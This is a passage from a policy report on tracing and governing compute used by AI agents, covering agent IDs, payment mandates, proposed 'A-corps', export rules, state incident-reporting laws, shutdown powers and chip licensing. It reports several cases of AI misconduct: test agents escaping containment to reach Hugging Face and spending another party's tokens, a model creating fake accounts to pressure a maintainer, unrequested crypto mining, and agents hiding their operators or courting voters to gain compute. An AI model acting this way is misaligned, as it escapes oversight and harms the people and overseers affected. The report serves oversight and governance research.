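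Competition law also restricts what rival providers may tell each other about their customers. Egan and Heim recommend official guidance on what is allowed. They find some encouragement in an earlier statement by US competition authorities that a well-designed system for sharing cyber threat information was unlikely to raise concerns. A warning about a stolen credential or a machine attacking others would fit that precedent fairly well, but a shared list of everyone who rents GPUs would be much harder to justify.

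## Identifying the agent behind an account or a payment

Even if cloud providers shared all the customer records the law allows, those records would identify customers, not the agents acting for them. To track an agent's compute, an investigator has to link each action to a particular agent, link that agent to its operator, and connect the machines, accounts and wallets the agent holds at different companies.

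All of these links were weak in the DN42 scan. The network's members couldn't verify that they were dealing with an AI agent and didn't know who its operator was, so they had nobody to warn. AWS knew whose account was paying for the five rented machines but had no reason to connect them with a conversation on a hobbyists' website.

### What an ID for an agent would contain

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, roughly one chat session or one agent working for one user. They identify instances rather than models because two copies of the same model can behave very differently if their users give them different instructions or an attacker hijacks one of them. Similarly, an aircraft tail number identifies one plane and can be used to find its maintenance record.

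Services can already see several things about whoever is contacting them, but none of these reliably identifies an agent:

| What a service sees | How it can lose track of an agent |
|---|---|
| API key or access token | It works with one service, so it can't link activity at two companies |
| User account | It doesn't separate several agents working for the same user |
| Internet address | It can change, and several users may share it |
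| The AI system's name in a request | Anyone can copy it |

The proposed ID combines an identifier with other information, called attributes. The first half of the identifier is the same for every instance of a system, and the second half is unique to each instance. Chan and colleagues suggest including as attributes the system's documentation, a record of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created the instance or that it created.

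The links between parent and child agents would be the most useful part for tracking compute. If an agent started ten helpers at each of four cloud providers, all 40 helpers' IDs would lead back to the same parent. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that creates helpers through several AI companies to make scam phone calls. The telephone company records each helper's ID, and the police follow the links to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably get there by tracing internet addresses, so the IDs might only save time.

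The company that runs the AI system would issue the ID when a user starts a new session and attach it to the requests the agent sends to other services. Those services would need to check that nobody altered the ID on the way, that the named company issued it, and that it belongs to the agent presenting it. An encrypted connection protects against alteration. A digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check, identifies the issuer. The issuer also has to tie the ID to the agent's own messages, or an attacker could attach a genuine ID to a different agent.

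An ID can pass all these checks and still contain wrong information. Chan and colleagues note that by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system's original safety documentation.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan, Wei and colleagues, proposes identity binding, which means verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to the agent. The name need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it when an investigation required, much as internet providers do with their customers' details. The paper also proposes certificates for facts about an agent, such as which tools it can use and how much it may do on its own. A certificate's value depends on who issues it. TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often made no checks, and a 2009 study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy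 than sites without one.

### Why an operator would accept one

An ID makes it easier to blame an agent's operator, so operators need a reason to adopt one. A service could offer higher usage limits to agents with IDs, or let them skip the puzzles that websites use to block bots. Some customers may also prefer agents that have an accountable person behind them. Governments could require IDs for the most consequential uses, and Chan and colleagues suggest in a 2024 paper starting with large financial transactions and services for contacting people. Renting GPUs would be a natural addition. For example, a provider could keep an agent's GPU quota at zero until it presented an ID.

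The paper recommends only limited experiments with agent IDs, and would still let agents without them use services. One reason is privacy. Companies could use an agent's ID to follow its user from site to site, as they do with web cookies, and a government could force the issuer to reveal who the user was. An agent that has worked for someone for a year may have left a detailed record of that person's life.

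### Agent identities in late 2026

Agents are getting identities that work within a single company or cloud sooner than identities that work everywhere. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent has its own identity, and AWS has previewed separate identities for agents. These identities can show which agent in an account started a machine, but another provider won't recognise them unless someone connects the two systems.

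*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that people commonly share their own credentials with agents instead of giving the agents separate identities. The agent's actions then appear in the logs as the person's. Long-lived keys are also weak evidence of identity, because anyone who finds one can use it.

NIST recommends giving each agent its own credentials, tied to the person or system operating it. NIST also points to tokens that work only for a program that can prove it holds a matching secret key. If the token that PocketOS's agent found in an unrelated file had worked this way, the agent could not have used it without the key.

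US standards work is at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) outlines a NIST project to distinguish agents from people, link agents to their users, and link actions to the agents that took them. The project would focus on agents inside businesses and leave outside agents from untrusted sources for later. It would therefore help operators track their own agents before it helped cloud providers assess agents run by strangers.

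The outline drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the conference session description *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In November, that description still called the demonstration project "planned." NIST has finished some related work, including guidelines on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse (NIST, 2026).

Internet standards groups have too many proposals for identifying agents. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes two independent proposals, both called AAuth. One extends OAuth, the standard that lets people give a program access to an account without sharing their password. The other is being used in work at the OpenID Foundation, and the Internet Engineering Task Force is developing a third approach. Until the groups agree on an approach, a provider that wants to check agents' identities has to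 choose one proposal or support several.

### Following one payment

An agent's purchases can also help identify it. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to let agents buy things with evidence that their users approved. As Zhu and Wang describe it, AP2 uses signed mandates for checkout and payment, followed by receipts.

Suppose an operator asks an agent to rent a test machine for no more than $20. The operator signs a mandate setting out what the agent may buy. The agent chooses a machine, and the provider draws up an order listing the item, price and seller. The checkout mandate ties the operator's approval to that order, while the payment mandate authorises the transfer. If someone changed the price to $200 along the way, the order would no longer match what the operator had signed. The provider takes the money, delivers the machine and issues a receipt.

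These records are good evidence that the holder of the operator's key approved the purchase and that the provider was paid. The operator would find it hard to deny approving the order, and the provider couldn't claim the order was larger than it was. But a signature doesn't prove that the operator read the order. If the agent can use the key, the signature doesn't even prove that a person was involved.

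The records also show little about what the agent has gained. In Zhu and Wang's example, the $20 machine came with an administrator's credential even though every record was in order. The operator could limit such powers in the mandate, but somebody would still have to check the delivered machine against those limits. The receipt doesn't show what the agent later runs on the machine. A free trial or a stolen machine may leave no payment record.

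Payments are more useful than accounts for linking resources at different companies. If an agent rents a $20 machine from each of five providers with the same card, each provider sees one small purchase, but the card company sees all five. The card company usually can't tell which agent made the purchases or how many GPUs it got, so an investigator would also need the providers' records.

### Paying from a wallet without a name

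A Bitcoin payment carries a digital signature, which proves that the holder of the wallet's key authorised the transfer. But nobody has to give a name to create a wallet. A wallet may belong to a person, a company or a program, and one agent could have many wallets.

Bitcoin wallets are only partly anonymous, because the ledger is public and anyone can follow coins from one wallet to another. Exchanges that turn coins into dollars often have to identify their customers, so a trail that reaches one may lead to a name. If a GPU seller reports a suspicious customer, an investigator can look up every other payment from the same wallet without asking a bank.

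Bitcoin purchases can be easier to link to each other than card purchases, but harder to link to a person. Using a new wallet for each purchase makes an agent's purchases harder to link to each other too. A seller who accepts cryptocurrency can still ask for identification, although the payment itself doesn't require it.

### Which AI did it?

Even with all these records, an investigator may not be able to tell how many agents there are. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which someone lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap open-weight agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The open-weight agents no longer exist, and no company or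 user admits to running the agent that approved the change.

Arbel and colleagues describe two kinds of identity for AI agents. "Thin" identity links an AI's actions to a responsible human, as Chan and colleagues' IDs are meant to do. "Thick" identity distinguishes individual agents, each with lasting and consistent goals, so that the law can influence an agent directly. Arbel and colleagues think thick identity is necessary because operators can't predict or watch everything their agents do. Similarly, if the law could punish only Walmart when an employee attacked someone, the employee would have less reason to hold back.

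Telling agents apart is hard. Many copies of a model may work towards one goal, but two copies may compete if one is told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. An agent may also change its model, instructions and memory one at a time until nothing of the original is left.

### A company run by AI

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which would avoid the need to count agents. It would be owned by humans and run by AIs, and it could hold money and compute, sign contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name.

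An A-corp's owner would give a secret master key to an AI manager, which could then issue limited permissions to helper AIs, such as permission to read network settings or spend up to $100. A public registry would list the A-corp's owners and the public keys needed to check these permissions, so a GPU seller could verify a helper's authority before accepting an order. Every action under the A-corp's keys would legally count as its own, so it couldn't escape responsibility by blaming a helper. Arbel and colleagues advise against running the system on a blockchain, because blockchains are designed for anonymity and for working without governments.

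Arbel and colleagues argue that control of resources would give the law leverage over the agents. Instrumental convergence is usually cited as a reason to fear capable AI, but they add that an agent that needs resources also has a reason to avoid losing them. If a court can take an A-corp's money and GPUs, its managers have a reason to obey the law even if they don't care about it.

The same incentive is supposed to produce thick identity. A manager that gives its master key to an AI with different goals may lose everything, so it should share control only with AIs that have the same goals. A-corps that choose badly would run out of money and close. Arbel and colleagues expect that, over time, the surviving A-corps will behave like single agents with consistent goals.

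The leverage depends on how much an A-corp has to lose. Suppose it could make $5,000 from an illegal scheme with a 20 percent chance of getting caught, in which case it would lose the profit and all its other assets. The expected gain is 0.8 × $5,000 = $4,000, so the threat deters the A-corp only if its other assets are worth more than $20,000, since 20 percent of that is $4,000. An A-corp with $2,000 would have little reason to obey. Arbel and colleagues would normally limit the owners' losses to their stake in the company, but they note that courts can hold owners personally liable for leaving a company with too little money.

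Leverage also requires an agent that thinks ahead. An agent that takes extra machines out of habit might not consider what its A-corp could lose.

### Would lawful ownership make accumulation easier?

If an A-corp needs assets before the law can influence it, the arrangement might help a dangerous agent build up the resources people worry about. Arbel and colleagues consider whether an agent might behave well only until it is strong enough to misbehave. They reply that agents would seek resources anyway, and that courts can see and confiscate what an A-corp owns. A steady legal income would also make breaking the law less attractive, and other A-corps that profit from a stable legal system would have a reason to help defend it.

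This reply addresses how agents would get resources better than how much they would get. Lawful ownership removes some obstacles to acquiring compute, such as the difficulty of opening an account without a legal identity. In the earlier worked example, halving the cost of extra compute raised the chance that acquiring it was worthwhile from 27 to 50 percent. A-corps might therefore reduce theft while increasing the total compute that agents control. Competition could increase it further, because the A-corps that survived would be the ones best at gaining and keeping resources.

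The owners could limit the growth by taking the profits and closing the company, but they would have little reason to close a profitable company. Arbel and colleagues also suggest that governments could tax A-corps or tie their permitted size to their record of good behaviour. A size limit would have to apply to all of an owner's A-corps combined, because a limit of sixteen GPUs per A-corp would let someone with ten A-corps have 160.

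Self-funded agents now earn so little that few could accumulate much wealth under any legal arrangement. The worry is more serious for future agents that can outcompete human businesses. Confiscation would work against those agents only while courts could still get data centres to enforce court orders.

### Agents that hide

IDs, mandates and A-corps all work best when the operator wants people to know who runs the agent. A cooperative operator attaches the ID, keeps it up to date and answers when somebody reports a problem. If the DN42 agent had carried a verified link to its operator, a member could have warned that person.

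An operator that wants to hide can run an open-weight model on its own machines, where no AI company issues an ID. Chan and colleagues suggest a free service to make IDs easy for such users to get, but users would still have to choose to get one. Online services could require an ID, but an agent might then pretend to be a person or an ordinary program. NIST warns that businesses may struggle to tell the difference, especially when an agent uses a person's credentials. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, one of Anthropic's models made fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer. A voluntary ID would not have linked those accounts if the model had left it off.

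An honest operator can also lose track of its agents. OpenAI meant to keep the agents in its July hacking test offline, but they sent requests to Hugging Face. OpenAI would probably have put IDs on its agents' approved traffic, but that labelling might have missed those requests.

Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration wouldn't be enough, because some sellers prefer not to know who their customers are. They would eventually require agents to register before taking significant public actions and require businesses to check that they had. Businesses that didn't check would share liability. An unregistered copy of a model would then have more difficulty buying compute, but it could still steal compute or find a seller outside the system.

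Widespread IDs could make agents without them easier to find. Suppose a provider can recognise a million automated customers, 100 of which are agents hiding their operators. If no customers had IDs, one in every 10,000 the provider checked would be a hidden agent. If 95 percent of the others had verified IDs, the provider could concentrate on the roughly 50,000 customers without one, and about one in 500 of those would be a hidden agent. This would fail if the hidden agents used stolen or borrowed IDs, and the innocent owners of those IDs might be blamed. Chan and colleagues therefore advise investigators not to rely on an ID alone.

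## Laws and public powers over access to compute

After an investigator traces an agent's machines, someone needs the legal power to shut them down or at least demand an explanation. The laws that come closest to granting this power were written for other purposes, and most concern foreign companies that want American chips or developers that train the largest models. An agent that rents sixteen GPUs usually falls into neither group.

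### The customer check that never took effect

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. According to Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024), the proposal carried out a January 2021 presidential order on malicious hacking and part of an October 2023 order on AI. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with hacking. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use* adds that the identity checks extended to foreign resellers, and that "special measures" could have restricted malicious hackers' access to American cloud services.

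The proposal seems to have been neither adopted nor formally dropped, so providers don't have to follow it. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed it as proposed in March 2025 in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, and no final rule appears to have followed. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the October 2023 order, which was the main basis for the training reports. The identity checks were based on the earlier order.

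Those checks might have hindered an agent that tried to open its own account. A provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking every customer for information, so the agent would have needed a plausible American identity. The checks would not have affected an agent working in an American operator's account. The training reports would not have helped either, because the October 2023 order set a provisional reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and sixteen H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed would take about 495 years to perform that many.

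### Export rules reach rented chips

American export controls restrict sales of advanced chips, above all to China, but for years they did not cover renting them. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could therefore often rent one in a third country.

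BIS began to close this gap through licence conditions. Since January 2026, anyone applying to ship certain AI chips to China or Macau has had to show that the buyer will check its customers and keep banned parties from using the chips remotely. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this requirement covers buyers who rent the chips out. The rule in the Federal Register also requires a list of remote users who are in, or have a parent company in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes further commitments when the buyer is a cloud provider.

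These conditions screen companies and people. If an approved company's agent takes more of the company's chips than it should, the names on the list are still correct and the exporter hasn't broken any promises.

A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Its purpose, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the chip restrictions ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the details. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers the chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to certain companies. These are companies that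 are headquartered, or whose parent company is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centres that already provided such services have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying its speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of roughly 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At October's transaction price, that many would cost $18 million a year. Sixteen H100s would reach 2 percent of the threshold.

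The rule adds up compute across linked data centres, which makes it harder to stay below the threshold by spreading work over several buildings. But an agent that rented from ten unrelated companies would have ten separate totals. The rule also depends on where a company has its headquarters, and an agent has none. An agent working for a Chinese company would be covered because of the company's location, but one that had escaped its American operator's control would not be covered, however much compute it used.

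The rule could still help indirectly. It requires data centres to perform "robust due diligence on their customers", including checking who owns or controls them (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). A data centre that investigates ownership to rule out Chinese parent companies may also discover a customer with no real owner.

The same rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS had already said it wouldn't enforce. The repealed parts included an export classification for AI model weights. An unauthorised copy of a closed model on a foreign server therefore now falls mainly under computer-crime and trade-secret law.

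### The bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power to regulate remote use of controlled items. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). As of the end of July, the Senate had not yet voted on it.

According to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), the bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item under US jurisdiction, over a network, from a different location than the item. BIS would decide later which chips and customers to regulate. The definition would probably cover a foreign company that rented GPUs through an agent, since the company is gaining access. It would not cover an American company's agent that rented the same GPUs without permission, because no foreign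 person is involved.

The Senate's wording may narrow the bill further. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank IAPS, argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. Agents can rent a hosted model as easily as a GPU, so a definition covering only one of these services would push them towards the other.

Another bill, the Chip Security Act, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. One method is to time how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives ten milliseconds after the message was sent came from at most 1,000 kilometres away. This could reveal that smugglers had moved a chip from Singapore to Beijing, but it would not detect an agent taking over a GPU in Virginia, because the GPU would not move.

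Supporters hope to pass chip legislation as part of the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of bills restricting chip sales to China, without naming them. Even if the group includes both of these bills and Congress passes them, BIS will gain stronger tools against foreign customers and smugglers but hardly any against agents.

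### What developers must report

State laws on AI developers come closer to the problem because they cover the behaviour of models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. As enacted, the law recognises four kinds:

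- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

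The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. It lists a model evading its developer's control as one way this could happen, but evasion alone doesn't count as an incident.

Unapproved use of compute will therefore rarely count as a reportable incident. Suppose a model secretly uses 1,000 H100s in its developer's own cluster for 30 days. At October's transaction price, the GPU time is worth about $2 million, 1/500 of the property threshold, and nobody is hurt. The developer would have to report it only under the fourth heading, which requires that the model deceived the developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the model used idle GPUs openly because nobody had set a limit, the fourth heading wouldn't apply, since there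 was no deception.

The Hugging Face incident is a harder case. No deaths or injuries are known, and the known losses are far below a billion dollars, so the fourth heading is again the only one likely to apply. OpenAI could point out that the agents were taking part in a test, but the exception might not protect it because it had designed the test to measure hacking, not to elicit deception of OpenAI. Lawyers could also disagree about whether the agents deceived the company or just found a way out that nobody was watching. Johnson reports that California has sued OpenAI over its agents' hacking, but such a case need not depend on SB 53.

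SB 53's other requirements do more to cover a developer's own clusters. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that covers internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer could mention unapproved GPU use in these summaries, but the law doesn't require a count of such cases.

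New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), reports that it also covers large developers with revenue above $500 million, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The version the legislature passed in 2025 defined an incident much more broadly, including a model acting without a user's request if this was demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. ROME's mining fits the first part of that wording well. Governor Kathy Hochul then agreed with legislators on changes that brought the law close to California's, so California's narrower definition probably applies.

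A shorter reporting deadline makes little difference if the developer discovers the incident late. OpenAI's model spent someone else's test tokens on 26 June, and the company found out 91 days later. If the incident had been reportable, California might not have learned of it until 106 days after it happened, and New York until 94 days after.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers describes it as similar to the other two, but the question here depends on a few words in a definition, which could still differ. Its most useful addition is an annual independent audit for large developers from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor could find cases that a developer had missed by comparing the jobs that ran on its GPUs with the jobs that people had approved,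 but someone would have to ask for that comparison.

Congress has considered a bill called the FRONTIER Act. After the Hugging Face incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add provisions on containing AI (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). A duty to contain a model could apply as soon as the model left its approved environment, even if no one had been hurt.

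### Europe's code and the White House accord

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act defines these as incidents that result in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Theft of GPU time would count only if the loss amounted to serious harm to property.

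The code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, is more specific. It gives companies five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, and its examples include a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems. The American state definitions described above cover this only when there is an injury or a catastrophic risk. The code also requires every signatory to assess the risk of loss of control. But it is unclear whether a model must be reported if it uses more GPUs than anyone approved while staying inside its developer's cluster, since it has not copied anything out or broken into any system. This is even less clear if the developer has never offered the model in Europe, because the Act mainly covers models that are on the market.

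In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made voluntary promises under an accord they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that they agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

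Until those standards exist, nobody can say whether unapproved compute use would breach them. They could cover such use more easily than a statute does, since a company can require approval for every job on its own GPUs without defining a catastrophe. But a breach of a voluntary promise doesn't by itself give the government the power to stop the unapproved use.

### Who can order a workload stopped

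Under a reporting law, officials learn that something has happened. Stopping a running agent requires shutting down its machines or cutting off the model it uses, and most of the people who can do this quickly are not officials.

| Who | What they can do | How fast | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Suspend a machine or account under its contract | Seconds once it decides | Its own data centres |
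| Court | Order a provider to act, or authorise a seizure | Hours to days in an emergency | Its own country, and abroad if the provider cooperates |
| US Treasury | Forbid Americans to deal with a named foreign person or company | At once after listing, but preparing a case takes longer | American companies, including their foreign branches |
| BIS | Require or refuse a licence for chips | Up to 90 days for existing services under the November rule | Data centres worldwide that use covered chips |
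| European Commission | Require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model | After a formal procedure | Models on the EU market |

No American agency appears to have a general power to order a cloud provider to stop a workload because an AI agent is running it without permission. The "special measures" in the 2024 proposal would have come closest, but they covered only foreign users and never took effect. Officials can still ask a provider to stop a workload voluntarily, and its contract will usually allow it to do so if it sees evidence of hacking or unpaid bills. The lack of a formal power therefore matters most when a reputable customer who pays on time objects.

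Courts have repeatedly granted Microsoft emergency orders against the operators of botnets, networks of hijacked computers, before the operators knew about the case. A lawyer could seek a similar order to stop an agent that had taken over other people's machines. The court would need a defendant, who might be an unnamed operator, and evidence linking particular servers to the harm. If the agent only used too much of its own operator's compute, the operator could switch the machines off without going to court.

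Stopping an agent by court order takes much longer when it runs in several countries. Suppose an agent has copies in Virginia, Frankfurt and Kuala Lumpur, each with a different local provider. A judge in Virginia can stop the first copy within a day. Formal requests to Germany and Malaysia for legal help often take months, whereas an agent that rents its model can copy its files to a new server in about a second. If all three copies used the same company's model, or the same provider's data centres, that company could stop them all without involving a foreign court.

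American courts can't direct China's large cloud providers. Axios, in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026), reports that the two governments announced regular talks on AI and a channel for AI incidents. If an American developer's agent were found running on servers in Shanghai, US officials could use the channel to warn their counterparts, who could order the Chinese provider to act. The channel can save time in finding the right person to call, but it doesn't oblige either country to shut anything down. A government that suspected the other of sending the agent deliberately might prefer to study it first.

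### Licences, caps and meters

Since the existing laws miss most small acquisitions, some people propose controlling compute before anyone uses it. A government could require a licence to hold or rent more than a certain amount. Customers would then have to prove that they qualify, and providers would refuse chips to anyone without a licence instead of having to recognise bad customers themselves. Licensing would work best against an agent trying to grow, since it would have to pass an official check to get from sixteen GPUs to several thousand.

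As with customer checks, a licensing threshold low enough to catch a small agent would also burden universities and start-ups. Officials could also use licences to favour particular companies or countries. Broad licensing has proved hard to sustain even for exports. The US government drafted a rule that would have required its approval to export AI chips anywhere in the world, then withdrew it in March 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports.

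A cap would go further by setting a maximum that nobody could exceed, even with approval. It is simple to state and leaves officials less room for favouritism, but it would block useful work, such as medical research, as well as dangerous work. One way to enforce a cap is to limit the connections between chips, so that only small groups of chips can work on the same task. This would hinder the training of a very large model, but a hundred separate copies of an agent could keep running.

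Metering built into the chips could apply to small users as well. Each chip would run only with a signed licence that stated how much compute it could perform and when the licence expired. The chip would check the signature and count its own operations, so it wouldn't need to contact anyone while it worked. Unlike a quota, the licence would limit total compute. A budget of 1.7 × 10²² operations would last 16 H100s about 30 days at 40 percent of their peak speed, or 32 H100s about 15 days. An agent that had stolen every password in the data centre still couldn't extend the budget without the key used to sign licences.

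The key used to license chips would be extremely valuable, because its holder could shut down a company's business or a foreign country's hospitals, and a thief could license anything. Existing chips lack the hardware that licensing requires, so for years an agent could look for older chips instead. An agent could also misuse a licensed chip until the license's budget ran out.

### A licence that depends on the people affected

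*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes that the people an agent affects should decide whether such a licence is renewed. Time is divided into periods, and in each one verified people spend a special currency to authorise the agent or to halt it. The agent has no currency and can't take part.

The system counts broad support more heavily than wealth. For each side, it adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the sum:

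S = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₘ)²

In the paper's example, five supporters give 4 units each, 20 in total, and one objector gives 36. The supporters' score is (5 × 2)² = 100 and the objector's is 36, so support leads by 64 even though the objector gave more.

The agent needs a larger lead to start than to continue, for example 50 to start and 20 to continue. With a lead of 64, it starts. If one supporter then drops out, the supporters' score falls from 100 to 64 and the lead falls to 28, which is enough to continue but not to start. If a second leaves, the lead disappears and the agent loses its authorisation. A minimum score for the supporting side also prevents a handful of people from authorising an agent that everyone else has ignored.

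A successful vote releases compute according to

β = min(Γ, ρ(S⁺ − S⁻, μ))

Here S⁺ and S⁻ are the two scores, ρ converts the lead into compute, and μ sets how much compute a given lead yields. Γ is a safety ceiling that experts certify separately, and it applies however popular the model is. The result becomes a signed licence that names the model, its compute budget and the dates. The hardware stops when the budget or the time runs out.

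Chandra and colleagues don't expect companies to offer this voluntarily as a product feature. A regulator could require it, a cooperative could choose it, or a laboratory could use a simpler version internally. To make it more attractive, Chandra and colleagues would limit a company's liability to a deposit as long as its agent stayed within the licence. If an authorised agent caused verified harm, the deposit would go to the objectors who suffered it.

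They consider the scheme a good fit for agents that allocate a city's electricity, manage a shared fund or run a shared laboratory. These have a definable community, mostly reversible effects, real disagreement about their use, and results that somebody can check. They rule out several other kinds:

- General-purpose chatbots, which have no definable community of users and whose harm doesn't depend on how much compute they use.
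- Personal assistants, which answer to one person, so there is nothing to vote on.
- Military systems and any others with irreversible effects, for which safety limits have to take priority over votes.
- Trading agents that compete against other people, because they have no legitimate electorate.

A company's private cloud agent serves a single operator, so it is more like the personal assistant than the city's electricity agent. The scheme therefore leaves out many of the agents in the recorded cases. It is also deliberately slow, because Chandra and colleagues think an instant off switch would invite abuse. They want a halt to be a pause followed by a review with a fair hearing, so an agent breaking into other companies' servers would have to be stopped by other means.

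The formula works only if each voter is a different person. If the objector with 36 units could pose as nine people with 4 units each, the objecting score would rise from 36 to (9 × 2)² = 324 and easily defeat the supporters. Supporters could do the same. Chandra and colleagues assume that some outside system prevents this, but agents have already created fake accounts to put pressure on people. An agent that could pass as a few dozen residents might use their votes to get itself more compute.

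An agent might not even need fake voters to gain compute. Chandra and colleagues identify an agent's influence over its own electorate as the main unsolved problem. Because people decide partly on the agent's past behaviour, it could behave well while its budget was small, persuade real voters to support it, and receive more compute through a valid vote. Chandra and colleagues would base compensation on verified results instead of public opinion, which would make a false reputation harder to build, but they have no proof that this would be enough. The safety ceiling would still limit the agent's compute, unless the agent had also persuaded the people who certified the ceiling.
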